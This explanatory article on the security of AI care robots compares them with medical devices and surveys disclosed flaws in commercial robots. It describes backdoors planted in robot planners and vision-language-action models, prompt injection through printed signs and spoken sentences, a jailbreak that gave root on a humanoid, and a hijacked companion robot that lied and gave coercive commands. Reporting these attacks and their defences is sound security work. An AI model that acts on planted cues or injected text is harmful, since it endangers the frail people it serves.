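# What medical device security teaches about securing AI care robots

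## What is an AI care robot, and why compare it with a medical device?

An AI care robot helps a person with daily living or care, and its behaviour comes at least partly from a learned model. A learned model is a program that is trained to behave as it does, rather than following rules written by an engineer. These robots lift people, feed them, fetch things, steady them as they walk, keep them company or do their housework. A connected medical device is legally regulated as a medical device, contains software and can exchange data with other systems. Examples are an infusion pump on a hospital network and a pacemaker that a clinic can read by radio.

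AI care robots and medical devices both act on people who may be unable to move away, and outsiders can sometimes gain access to both through their software. Makers and regulators of medical devices have worked publicly on that problem since at least 2013. Care robots are only now reaching homes, so it makes sense to ask how much of that work their makers can use.

### The robots of 2026

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, apart from robot vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many older adults have to a care robot is a speaker with an AI voice assistant. ElliQ, a companion for older people, is a similar device in the form of a swivelling tabletop machine. It can hold a conversation but cannot fetch a glass.

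The Californian company Hello Robot launched Stretch 4 in May 2026 at $29,950. The robot is a wheeled post with a telescoping arm and a gripper. It is 160 cm tall, weighs 46 kg and, according to Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4*, can hold 2.5 kg with the arm extended. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs one in the apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. It reminds Brian, who has dementia, to exercise, eat, drink and wash, following a care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall. The washing prompt comes only after he has entered the bathroom, a fixed rule that an engineer could find in the code. The robot also has an onboard computer that can run AI models, but the company would rather host other firms' models than build its own.

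Some users steer Stretch themselves, and then a learned model matters very little. Storied's *Home is where the robot is* describes how Henry Evans, who is paralysed, controlled a Stretch with a web app and a device that turned small head movements into cursor movements. He used the robot to feed himself and scratch his head. The datasheet from Hello Robot (2026) limits Stretch 4 to research, development and laboratory use because it still lacks certification under US limits on radio emissions.

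NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, relies much more on learned models. It is a soft-bodied humanoid for general housework, priced at $20,000 or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026). It is designed to move using a learned model named Redwood, while a separate language model interprets what people say to it. In October, however, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that NEO was on sale but was controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. NEO was also slow when the journalist Stephen Witt visited 1X, taking more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water. Still, KQED's *Inside Silicon Valley's Race to Build a Home Robot* put the number of people who had paid a deposit at more than 10,000. Helping elderly or disabled people is a long-term aim that 1X admits it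 is still refining, according to Abdullahi's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

Lifting people is the hardest job on the list, and the most impressive result comes from AIREC, a research robot that is not for sale. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports what the team believes is the first transfer of a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid without human intervention. AIREC learned the movement in simulation through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. In the physical demonstration, however, the team replayed a recorded motion, so the robot did not adjust to what happened in its arms, and the same recording sometimes failed. The mannequin weighed 15 kg. The team estimates that holding a 50 kg person would take about 375 newton-metres at each shoulder, but AIREC's motors are rated for 220.

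Simpler machines are already in trials. The Chinese news article *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes two series of care robots from the Shenzhen company Zuowei for toileting, bathing, feeding, transfers, walking and dressing. It says care homes and community centres in several places are piloting similar products. In Japan, the care-home operator Charm Care is investing ¥300 million in donut robotics, which makes a humanoid named cinnamon. The two companies have run experiments together since July 2026, according to the APOC Wire press release *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

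A care robot in 2026 may be controlled by fixed rules, a learned model or a person wearing a headset, and often by some combination of these. The combination matters for security because each kind of control can fail differently.

### One drink of water

A person in an armchair asks for water and the robot brings it. The sequence below combines parts of NEO, Stretch 4 and AIREC, because no single product does all of it this way.

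1. The person speaks. On NEO, a language model that runs outside the robot works out from the voice and the conversation what the person wants, as 1X's *Introducing Redwood AI* (2025) explains. Prompts enter here. A prompt is the text or speech that a model takes as input, and it usually includes standing instructions from the developer along with the person's own words. The microphones will also pick up the television.

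2. The robot finds the bottle and the person. Stretch 4 has two lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), three cameras on its head, another on its wrist, and six laser sensors around the base for cords, rugs and steps. In a home it can also draw on sensors installed in the rooms to establish where it is and who is there. All of this is sensor data. The robot has no other access to the room, so if the data are wrong, its picture of the room is wrong.

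3. A model turns the picture and the request into movement. NEO's Redwood is a vision-language-action model: it takes camera images and an instruction in words, and it outputs robot movements. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training has set. No line of code specifies how the fingers close around a wet bottle, and an engineer who opened the file of weights would find only numbers.

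4. Ordinary software drives the motors. AIREC's learned policy, as its makers trained it, proposes small changes to 35 joint positions thirty times a second, and a conventional controller limits and smooths them before it moves the joints. The physical robot also has a monitor that halts it if its balance point leaves the area that its base supports. Engineers wrote these parts, and other engineers can read and test them. The operating system, the camera drivers and the network code are ordinary software too.

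5. The robot hands over the drink. Stretch 4 can hold the bottle out while the person drinks through a straw, so nobody has to catch anything. NEO's hands sense touch and control their force, although Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that good hands still need reliable autonomy behind them.

6. Somewhere else, a server is involved. If the model fails, a remote operator may take over through the robot's cameras. Records of the attempt may go back to the maker for training, which is part of 1X's plan for its first customers. Updates come the other way, and they can contain new code, new weights or both.

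If the water ends up in the person's lap, the cause might be a bug in the controller, a gap in the training, a misheard sentence or sunlight on a lidar. The person in the armchair can't tell which. Security people also have to consider whether somebody caused any of these failures on purpose, which researchers have shown is possible through weights, prompts and sensors as well as code.

### Four terms from medical device security

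A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to make a system do something its maker and user did not intend. It exists whether or not anyone ever uses it. In September 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, warned of a vulnerability in Medtronic's MiniMed 600 insulin pumps. A person nearby who gained access while the pump was pairing with its other components could have made it deliver too much or too little insulin.

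A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one specific known vulnerability. For example, CVE-2021-44228 identifies a flaw in Log4j, logging software used in many products. Without a shared label, a hospital, a pump maker and a government agency could not easily tell that they were worried about the same vulnerability.

A patch is a software change that removes or reduces a vulnerability in products already in use. Abbott issued one for its pacemakers in August 2017, after an independent research firm found weaknesses in them the year before. Software can't fix every flaw. When Fresenius Kabi released new software versions for its Agilia infusion system in 2021, it also found that about 1,200 pumps would need hardware changes.

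A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a marketed product that breaks the law or may cause harm. It need not involve sending the product back. For the MiniMed 600 flaw, Medtronic issued an "Urgent Medical Device Correction", a notice with steps for users to take. In 2019, however, the FDA recommended that patients replace some older MiniMed Paradigm pumps.

### An infusion pump beside a care robot

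An infusion pump pushes fluid, usually containing a drug, into a patient at a rate that a nurse has set. It looks nothing like a humanoid robot, but the two have much in common in terms of security.

Both can hurt a frail person directly, a pump through the dose it delivers and a robot through its weight and grip. Aaron Edsinger, Hello Robot's chief executive, argues in the company's launch announcement that physics alone can make full-size humanoids dangerous when a system fails. O'Brien also mentions the danger to people with limited mobility if a humanoid trips. Edsinger sells a rival design, so he is not neutral, but the physics is hard to dispute.

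Both can also be reached over a network. In 2015 the pump maker Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that someone could get into its Symbiq pump remotely through a hospital's network. A home robot may have more connections than a pump needs, including a phone app, a language model on a distant server and a remote operator.

Hospitals commonly keep pumps for about ten years, far longer than most people keep a phone. Nobody knows yet whether care robots will last as long, since the first Stretch dates only from 2020. A household that has spent $20,000 or $30,000 on one will probably want to use it for many years, and the maker would need to keep a security team for all of that time.

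Owners of medical devices and care robots also depend on the maker. A hospital cannot rewrite a pump's software, just as a NEO owner cannot retrain its Redwood model. Stretch is a partial exception, since a competent owner could repair its open-source code. But when one company builds a robot's body and another supplies the model, it is less clear who should be responsible for a fault.

Pumps and care robots differ more than this list of similarities might suggest. A pump has a narrow, specified function, so a tester can write down in advance exactly what it should do at a given rate and volume. 1X said in January 2026 that its new world model, which predicts how a scene will unfold on video, lets its NEO robot turn any request into an action (The Robot Report, *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks*, 2026). No tester could write down the right response to every possible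 request. The company's claim is surely overstated, but even for the single task of lifting a person, Miller and colleagues concede that a typical neural-network policy comes with no formal guarantee that small changes in the situation will not produce unsafe actions.

This makes a vulnerability harder to define. Deciding whether a system did something its maker and user "did not intend" requires knowing what they intended. For a pump, the prescription records that. If a robot hands a full mug to a person with a tremor, it may have a flaw or poor training, or it may have done exactly what someone asked. A maker who receives such a report must first work out which of these happened, and pump security practices offer little help with that.

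Care robots and medical devices also tend to work in different surroundings. A hospital pump has nurses nearby and technicians who maintain it. Brenda Marquis used to fear leaving her husband at home for long, but now she goes out for groceries or mahjong while the robot stays with him. This is a real gain for both of them, but it also means that when something goes wrong, the only person in the room may be the one least able to deal with it. The difference is one of degree, since insulin pumps and some patient monitors are also used at home. However, those devices fall under medical device law, and many home robots may not.

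### What the FDA says about harm

The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists eighteen alerts from June 2013 to January 2025 about pumps, pacemakers, patient monitors, gene sequencers and widely shared software components. The FDA states there that in each case it "is not aware of any patient injuries or deaths associated with cybersecurity incidents", or of anyone purposely targeting a specific device or system in clinical use.

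The list covers more than eleven years and includes devices that a stranger could have commanded remotely, and US law requires makers, importers and health facilities to report certain device problems. If attackers had often and visibly injured patients through these flaws, some cases would probably have surfaced. The public record does not support the claim that hacked pacemakers are an established cause of death.

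It is much weaker evidence that no harm has occurred. An overdose from a pump someone had tampered with would look like a faulty pump or a nurse's mistake, and no report would mention an intruder unless someone suspected one and examined the device. Clinicians and patients also report only if they choose to. The wording is also narrow. An early FDA notice, reproduced by beSpacific, described malware infecting or disabling network-connected medical devices. Dark Reading's *Medical Devices Subject To Cyberattack, FDA Warns* quotes what appears to be the same notice as saying that the FDA knew of no injuries from these incidents and no deliberate targeting. So malware was getting into devices in clinical use, apparently without anyone having aimed it at them.

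Harm can also be indirect. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, warns that attacks on devices could delay critical care or shut down a hospital's operations. A delayed treatment will rarely be recorded as a cyber injury. The FDA adds that flaws left without a patch or other remedy could let intruders issue commands to a device and harm patients. In 2019 it warned about URGENT/11, a set of flaws in communication software that affected an infusion pump among other products, and said the risk of harm if nobody addressed them "could be significant".

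None of the eighteen alerts is about a care robot, so the statement gives no information about how often people have tampered with these robots.

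## What security flaws have been found in robots already on sale?

Researchers have found serious security flaws in humanoid robots, robot dogs, robot vacuums and talking toys that are already on sale. Hardly any of these machines are care robots, but their flaws are still the best evidence available. Most of the published flaws are in the wireless setup, phone app or cloud account, and a care robot has much the same parts.

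In 2017 the security consultancy IOActive reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities in home, business and industrial robots, after what its researchers called initial work. The flaws included insecure communications, weak checks on who was connecting, poor cryptography and memory errors. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes a cruder flaw in wheeled robots that carry loads around workplaces, made by the Danish company MiR. MiR had printed the robots' default wireless passwords in its user guides, so even an unskilled attacker could take over a robot. The finders confirmed the flaw on two models, and MiR said three others might have it too.

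### Unitree in 2025 and 2026

Unitree is a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, and many university laboratories use its machines. Researchers published two large sets of flaws in its robots within a year, and the company handled the second much better than the first.

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in the Bluetooth setup of Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots. *Defending the Robotic Brain*, a post by the security company VicOne, lists three kinds of weakness: encryption keys built into the product, login checks that were easy to bypass, and command injection, in which a machine runs an outsider's text as an operating system command. Four of the flaws have CVE numbers. Together they gave an attacker root, meaning complete control of the robot's computer, and one compromised robot could infect others within Bluetooth range.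 Anyone who gets a built-in key from one robot can also use it on the others that share it.

IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May, made little progress and stopped getting replies in July, so they went public. On 29 September the article's editors added a statement from Unitree saying it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Nobody outside the company had yet checked the fixes.

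On 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published security flaws he had found in the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate ways for someone nearby to gain root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. The weaknesses were conventional. The robot accepted Bluetooth setup messages from strangers, and its software mishandled files and memory. Unitree's cloud service also gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking whether the customer owned that robot. Laflamme says the attack could spread from robot to robot, but he tested this only with two robots in one room.

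Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, weeks before Laflamme published, and he says this breaks the attack he had demonstrated. It was less clear whether the software on the robot itself had been fixed. On 28 August, The Hacker News could find no guidance from Unitree that named a fixed version. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says that Unitree released new firmware (the robot's built-in software) on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not tested it. He praised Unitree's security team for responding quickly and earned $6,700 in bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws).

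The bad publicity of 2025 may explain the change, but these are the accounts of two sets of researchers, and Laflamme may have reached more helpful people. The flaws also continued. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), published on 24 October, records another command injection flaw, in several software versions of Unitree's Go2 robot dog. The flaw scores 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale of severity. OffSeq knew of no attacks that used it.

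### Robot vacuums and their servers

The phone app for a home robot often sends commands through the maker's server, so an owner can start the vacuum cleaner from work. The server must therefore check that the person making each request owns the robot. Unitree's cloud service failed to make this check for the G1 EDU's keys, and two vacuum cleaner makers had similar problems in 2026.

Each of Shark's connected vacuums had a digital certificate that identified it to Amazon Web Services, the cloud service that Shark used. A researcher known as tokay0 found that these certificates carried far too many permissions, so one vacuum's certificate could be used to command others in the same cloud region. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought and gained remote control of the second. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera feed, the stored map of the home and the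 Wi-Fi password.

tokay0 then monitored a single region for a day, during which over 1.5 million Shark serial numbers appeared. Some 674,000 of these machines responded in a way that he connected with the command feature. Those vacuums were visible on the network, and nobody has shown that an outsider controlled any of them. SharkNinja, the maker, says it "completely addressed" the problem, and tokay0 records a patch on 20 July 2026. Since the maker and the finder agree, this is one of the better-confirmed fixes on record. Modern Robotics reports no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja made the change on its own servers, so owners did not have to install anything.

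The Romo, a robot vacuum from the drone maker DJI, had a similar problem in February. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers treated one customer, Sammy Azdoufal, as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched live video, switched on microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the problem to the technology site The Verge instead.

DJI first said that it had fixed the flaw the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed The Verge thousands of robots still reporting in, including the journalist's own review unit, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. DJI later admitted a fault in how its servers checked permissions and said it had released patches on 8 and 10 February. Azdoufal said that other flaws remained, including one that let someone bypass the camera feed's PIN. The maker's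 statement is often the only public evidence that a flaw has been fixed, and DJI's first statement was wrong.

Fixing flaws in the robot itself usually means installing new firmware on every machine. A GCVE advisory covers flaws in vacuums and lawnmowers from the Chinese company Ecovacs. Someone within Bluetooth range, or with suitable network access, could take complete control of some of these robots. Some of the flaws also gave access to cameras and microphones. The advisory lists fixed versions for several models and recommends updating both robot and app. It describes its list of affected products as incomplete, so a model missing from the list may still be vulnerable.

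### Companion robots

Energize Lab's Eiliko is a small talking robot that answers using a large language model. It is a toy whose users include children, but people confide in it much as a lonely adult might confide in a companion robot. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation that The Verge published in October 2026, based on Azdoufal's work. He could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children.

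The company's service had also analysed the conversations to build profiles with names, ages, jobs, relationships and personality traits. One described a 52-year-old woman who "currently feels isolated" and had trouble trusting her family. Azdoufal could search the conversations by word, and one search found people asking about death. To check that the access was real, a reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, during which it said, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

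Azdoufal could also change what the robot said. *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* (Boero, 2026) describes this as a remote hijacking of its personality. After Azdoufal altered the reporter's robot, it used the wrong name, Martha, said the reporter's parents had been killed in a car crash, and argued that the Earth is flat. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, and it advised against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal says an attacker could do the same to every Eiliko at once. This is an inference from his demonstration on the reporter's robot, but a plausible one given how much of the service he could reach.

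Azdoufal got in through weaknesses in the service around the robot's language model, though researchers have also attacked learned models directly. Once he could rewrite the robot's memory and alter how its language model responded, the model produced the lies in fluent conversation. A person with dementia might have no way of recognising such lies from a care robot. According to TechSpot, Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, so owners have no explanation from the maker of what went wrong.

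The Enabot Ebo Air is a small mobile robot that entertains families and their pets. Modux, a security laboratory, found that an attacker could drive it around, use its camera, record video and speak through it. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* reports that the owner would not have known. The flaw has since been fixed.

### A robot dog without a login

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged robot dog for armed forces and security teams, is very different from a care robot. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on three high-severity flaws that Spanish researchers found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app.

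INCIBE's advisory describes three flaws in a Ghost Robotics robot. The first is a missing login, so anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras, steer it, change its sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop. The other two could let an outsider join the operator's session unnoticed, or cut the operator off and prevent them from taking back control. According to the advisory, "no solution has been reported at this time". Ghost Robotics may have been working on a fix that INCIBE had not heard about, but a customer reading the advisory had no update to install.

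Makers of care robots should study the two flaws in the operator's link in particular. NEO's maker relies on remote operators to take over when the learned model cannot handle a situation. That is a sensible safety measure, but it works only if the operator can get and keep control. If someone cut the link while a robot was steadying a person on the stairs, the robot would have to reach a safe position by itself.

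### Counting the flaws

These cases don't show how common such flaws are. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database that might help show this. It covers publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group's first analysis uses data up to 16 November, and Modern Robotics reports the main figures.

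| What the group counted | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 (all types) | 79.1% |
| Attack possible over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 (robots only) | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 (robots only) | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 (robots only) | 31.8% |

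Only eight of the 1,134 records describe a flaw that requires an attacker to touch the hardware. The second row may matter more to someone who depends on a robot. About two-thirds of the robot records describe flaws that an attacker could use without the user clicking on anything or making a mistake, so advice to be careful would not have prevented an attack.

The group found no confirmation of a fix for 128 robot records, about half the total, whereas 90% of AI software records have a confirmed fix. Some of those 128 flaws may have been fixed without public notice. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair in the public code, but a robot maker can change its servers or firmware without telling anyone. If tokay0 had not recorded the date of Shark's patch, the only evidence for it would be SharkNinja's statement. Part of the forty-point gap is therefore probably due to unreported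 fixes. I doubt they account for all of it, though, because a Vision 60 advisory lists no fix and the person who found the G1 EDU flaw has not tested the update for it.

The safety figure comes from the group's own analysis, and the group stresses that the figure does not describe proven attacks. Whether a flaw could have "serious" physical effects depends on the machine and on who is nearby. A humanoid that falls beside someone with a walking frame could break that person's hip, whereas in an empty laboratory it would damage only itself. Modern Robotics does not explain what test the group applied or how it chose the records.

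The choice of records could change the percentages a great deal. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, from the Spanish robot security company Alias Robotics, describes an earlier collection of more than 280 flaws, which was the source of the 2020 MiR entry. The new database appeared years later but has only 255 robot records, probably partly because Alias Robotics also accepted simple bugs and weaknesses that nobody had shown to be exploitable. Neither number covers every flaw, since both depend on which robots researchers examined, and one determined researcher can add several records for a single product.

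VicOne, a company that sells security products, helped to build the database. According to the CTFtime page *robotichackingcommunity*, the Robotic Hacking Community's organisers are the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7. VicOne calls the community vendor-neutral, but the company benefits when robots look insecure. The counts shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, since the database is open and other people can check its entries, but VicOne's commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the analysis.

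### Where the weaknesses recur

Wireless setup was a weak point in both sets of Unitree flaws. It is hard to secure because a new robot has no network connection and no record of who owns it, yet it must accept instructions from someone. A maker who wants setup to be easy may let the robot accept them from anyone nearby.

The G1 EDU, the Shark vacuums and the Romo all had flaws involving cloud accounts. These flaws expose the most people, because one server handles every robot the company has sold, but they are also the fastest for the maker to fix. Keys and passwords are the other recurring weakness. The 2025 Unitree robots had built-in keys, the MiR robots had published passwords, and each Shark certificate opened far more than its own vacuum. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) also predicts that attackers will concentrate on credentials and cloud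 services, along with the channels that deliver robots' updates. None of the cases above involved a hijacked update.

Makers know how to prevent most of these flaws. A server can check that a user owns the robot, and a factory can give each robot its own key with narrow permissions. Other connected products routinely use these measures, and care robot makers could adopt them without solving any open problem in AI.

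Whether makers of care robots have done so is mostly unknown. None of the cases above concerns NEO, Stretch 4 or ElliQ. The closest cases are the two companion robots and a Hypershell exoskeleton, a powered frame that assists the wearer's legs, which researchers compromised with the help of an AI agent. Outsiders tend to test what they can afford to buy. tokay0 bought two vacuums and The Verge's reporter bought a toy, but few independent researchers will spend $20,000 on a humanoid to take it apart, and NEO has only just begun to reach homes. Stretch is easier to examine because its code is open source, so a researcher can read it without buying the robot.

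## Can a robot's behaviour be changed without changing its code?

Researchers have made robots misbehave without editing their programs, by tampering with a model's training, by placing text where a camera would pick it up, and by interfering with cameras and microphones. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, laboratories and conference demonstrations, and none of the machines involved was a care robot.

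The flaws in Unitree's robots and Shark's vacuums were mostly programming mistakes. Flaws in a learned model come from the way such models work, so a robot can have them even if its programmers made no mistakes.

### Weights

Training goes through many examples, adjusting the model's weights slightly each time so that its output moves closer to what the example shows. The finished weights contain whatever patterns were in the examples, including any the developers didn't know about. If someone slips in examples that always pair a particular cue with a harmful action, the model learns that connection along with its ordinary skills. The result is a model backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the cue is present. A tester who doesn't know the cue is unlikely to see anything wrong.

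In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University (2025) planted backdoors in task planners, which turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps for a robot. They copied a common arrangement in robotics, in which a large language model on a central server does the planning and a small set of extra weights adapts it to household work. In this scenario, the attacker either supplies the training data for the extra weights or has access to the training process. The large model on the server stays unchanged.

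The experiments covered seven language models, all with openly available weights. When the cue was present, the planners produced between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps that the team had trained into them. When it was absent, at least 99.4% of their output was free of such steps. The team also ran plans from five of the models in a household simulator, for six chores such as reading a book or turning on a light. For all five models, the tampered planner did slightly better on average than the clean one, but results for single chores varied so much that the improvement probably means nothing. A buyer who compared the two planners on housework would have had no reason to reject the tampered one.

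The team then connected a tampered planner to an industrial arm on a wheeled base, in a laboratory with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included the cue, the robot picked up the knife and used it on the toy hand. This single demonstration shows that a physical robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would succeed.

The team presented its work at IROS, a large robotics conference, in autumn 2026. Koetsier (2026) covered it in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, although the robot was an arm on wheels, not a humanoid. Koetsier wrote that the robot's main programming looks normal during security checks. That is plausible, since the large model is unchanged, but the team ran no such checks. The team also had no data on healthcare tasks and left defences for future work.

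An attacker would also have to get the cue into the robot's instructions, which in a home might mean being in the room. But a backdoor can be triggered by accident. When unrelated words replaced the cue in tests, up to 2.5% of requests still produced the harmful plan.

*TMT* (2026) describes a monitor for catching backdoors in vision-language-action models. The monitor tracks the numbers inside the model while the robot works. It learns their usual pattern from normal runs and raises an alarm when that pattern changes, without needing to know the cue that triggers the backdoor. *TMT* set up the monitor on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others, against three backdoors published by other researchers.

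| What the backdoor did | Tampered runs detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted the task | 100% | 0.57% |
| Sent the robot after a different goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| Made the gripper open | 73.6% | 0% |

If a robot does fifty small jobs a day, a false alarm rate of 8.57% would mean about four needless stops every day. The lowest rate above zero would mean about two a week, which a household might tolerate. In tests on a physical arm, with 30 runs for each of two tasks, the monitor caught every tampered run and raised no false alarms. A much simpler existing method did equally well in those tests. A false alarm rate of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed in so few runs.

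Most of the monitor's success on unfamiliar tasks came from a component that the team could set up only after the backdoor had gone off once during a familiar task. Without that component, the monitor caught just 15.2% of the gripper-opening runs. Even with it, the alarm for this backdoor came on average between five and six model decisions after the cue, by which time a robot might already have dropped a cup.

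The same team tried to remove the backdoors by training a copy of the model to act the same way with or without the cue. With the cue present, success on the original tasks rose from almost nothing to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and ordinary performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. But this training used scenes that contained the cue, which a maker who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the cue could not produce. Further training on clean data may not help either, because the backdoor in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) was designed to survive it.

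Another approach is to hide the cue from the model. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds a part of the camera image taking up an abnormal share of the model's attention, masks it and fills in the gap. The robot then carries on without any retraining. The defence in *TrustVLA* (2026) also finds and masks a small region of the picture. In the *TMT* comparison, it caught every run of the disruptive backdoor, but only 18% of the runs where a backdoor changed the goal and 0.4% of those where one opened the gripper. It was not designed for the latter two, and the comparison comes from a rival team. Still, a defence that catches every known backdoor may miss almost every run of a new one.

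*TrustVLA* also notes that end users cannot audit how a model was trained. A care robot maker that buys its model from another company may have much the same problem.

### Prompts

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any other text as one sequence. It has learned to act on text that reads like an instruction, and it cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. Cameras make this worse because, as Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHAI*, models that take in images convert them into the same kind of internal representation as text and process the two together. Words on a poster can therefore affect the model much as words from the owner would. Prompt injection is the use of text or speech in a model's surroundings that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

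Earlier research focused on jailbreaking, in which the person giving the robot orders gets the model to break its rules. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from Penn's ASSET Center, describes a study that automated this and succeeded every time. Prompt injection can happen without any misbehaviour by the user, who may not know about it.

In 2026 VicOne, the security company that helped build the robot vulnerability database, changed a robot dog's behaviour without changing its code at a conference in Taiwan. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (12 June) describes the setup. The dog ran a vision-language-action model that VicOne's researchers had trained. When it saw a picture of a boxer, it took up a fighting pose, and when it saw a picture of a smiling woman, it made a heart shape with its front legs. A researcher then laid a printed flyer over part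 of the woman's picture. The dog ran its model again and threw punches instead.

The demonstration involved one robot on a stage, with no success rate or defence reported. VicOne had taught the dog to punch, so the flyer only switched it from one trained response to another. VicOne sells robot security, so it had good reason to pick a striking example. Still, the dog was running on its own model and nobody was steering it, so switching off a remote control would not have prevented the punch.

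Burbano and colleagues provide the measurements that the demonstration lacks. They tested misleading signs on three simulated systems, and the highest success rates were 95.5% against a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% against a driving system and 72.8% against a drone looking for a place to land. On a physical robotic car, the highest rate was at least 87%. The team had optimised these signs, so a hastily written notice would do much worse. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the team also outlined possible defences. Care robots are very different from vehicles and drones, but they also have to find their way around spaces full of printed words.

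The closest published work to care concerns smart glasses. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on images of more than 200 real places, photographed through AI glasses. Some of the situations involved blind or partially sighted people asking their glasses where the exit is or whether the path ahead is safe. Text planted in the scene could make a model give the wrong answer, and the wearer would be unlikely to notice some of that text. The highest attack success rate was 96% in simulation and 60% in real scenes. Glasses cannot physically move the wearer, but someone who trusts a wrong answer could walk into a stairwell.

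Li and colleagues also tried two defences. One looks for suspicious text in the picture and covers it before the model receives the image. The other watches for abnormal activity inside the model's image-processing stage and weakens it. They report that both made the attacks less successful while leaving the glasses useful for their ordinary tasks. The first defence would be difficult to use in a home, because a care robot that fetches medicine needs to read the label, and the filter could mistake the instructions printed there for an attack.

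At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, researchers used prompt injection to take control of the whole computer in Unitree's G1, a commercial humanoid robot. The G1 uses a ChatGPT language model to interpret voice commands. Qu, Xu and Xiao say in *Skynet Starter Kit* that one spoken or typed sentence was enough to make the robot's AI agent run system commands with root privileges. This gives access to the head camera's video, according to heise's *39C3*. The researchers say that, combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, the attack offered a route to any Unitree robot connected to the internet.

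The problem arose because the language model tended to act on cleverly phrased text and the agent had permission to run commands as root. That permission was an ordinary design decision that an engineer could reverse. heise includes Unitree's response to a separate radio flaw, which the company said it could fix only in the next generation of hardware, but no response about the language model. The researchers also showed a G1 punching a test dummy at a codeword, but they had patched the firmware to make it do so, which is conventional tampering.

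### Sensors

A robot's model has learned which movements go with which sensor readings, so readings unlike anything in its training may produce a movement that nobody intended. Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals so that the machine misperceives its surroundings.

Mistakes of this kind can grow. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how a false image changes the robot's movement, which changes what the camera sees, so the next decision starts from the new error. Unlike a program that labels photographs, which makes its mistake once, a robot that reaches slightly to the left of a cup will make its next decision from the wrong place.

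Lu, Chen and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of these attacks in *Phantom Menace* (2025). They chose eight published methods that use light, sound or electromagnetic signals to interfere with sensors, six for cameras and two for microphones. They first simulated the attacks against four vision-language-action models on four groups of tasks, then repeated them on a physical arm that picked up and placed blocks, with ten attempts for each combination. The table totals their results for the six camera methods.

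| Tasks completed by the physical arm | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Six kinds of camera interference | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Spoken instruction drowned out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| False spoken command added | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

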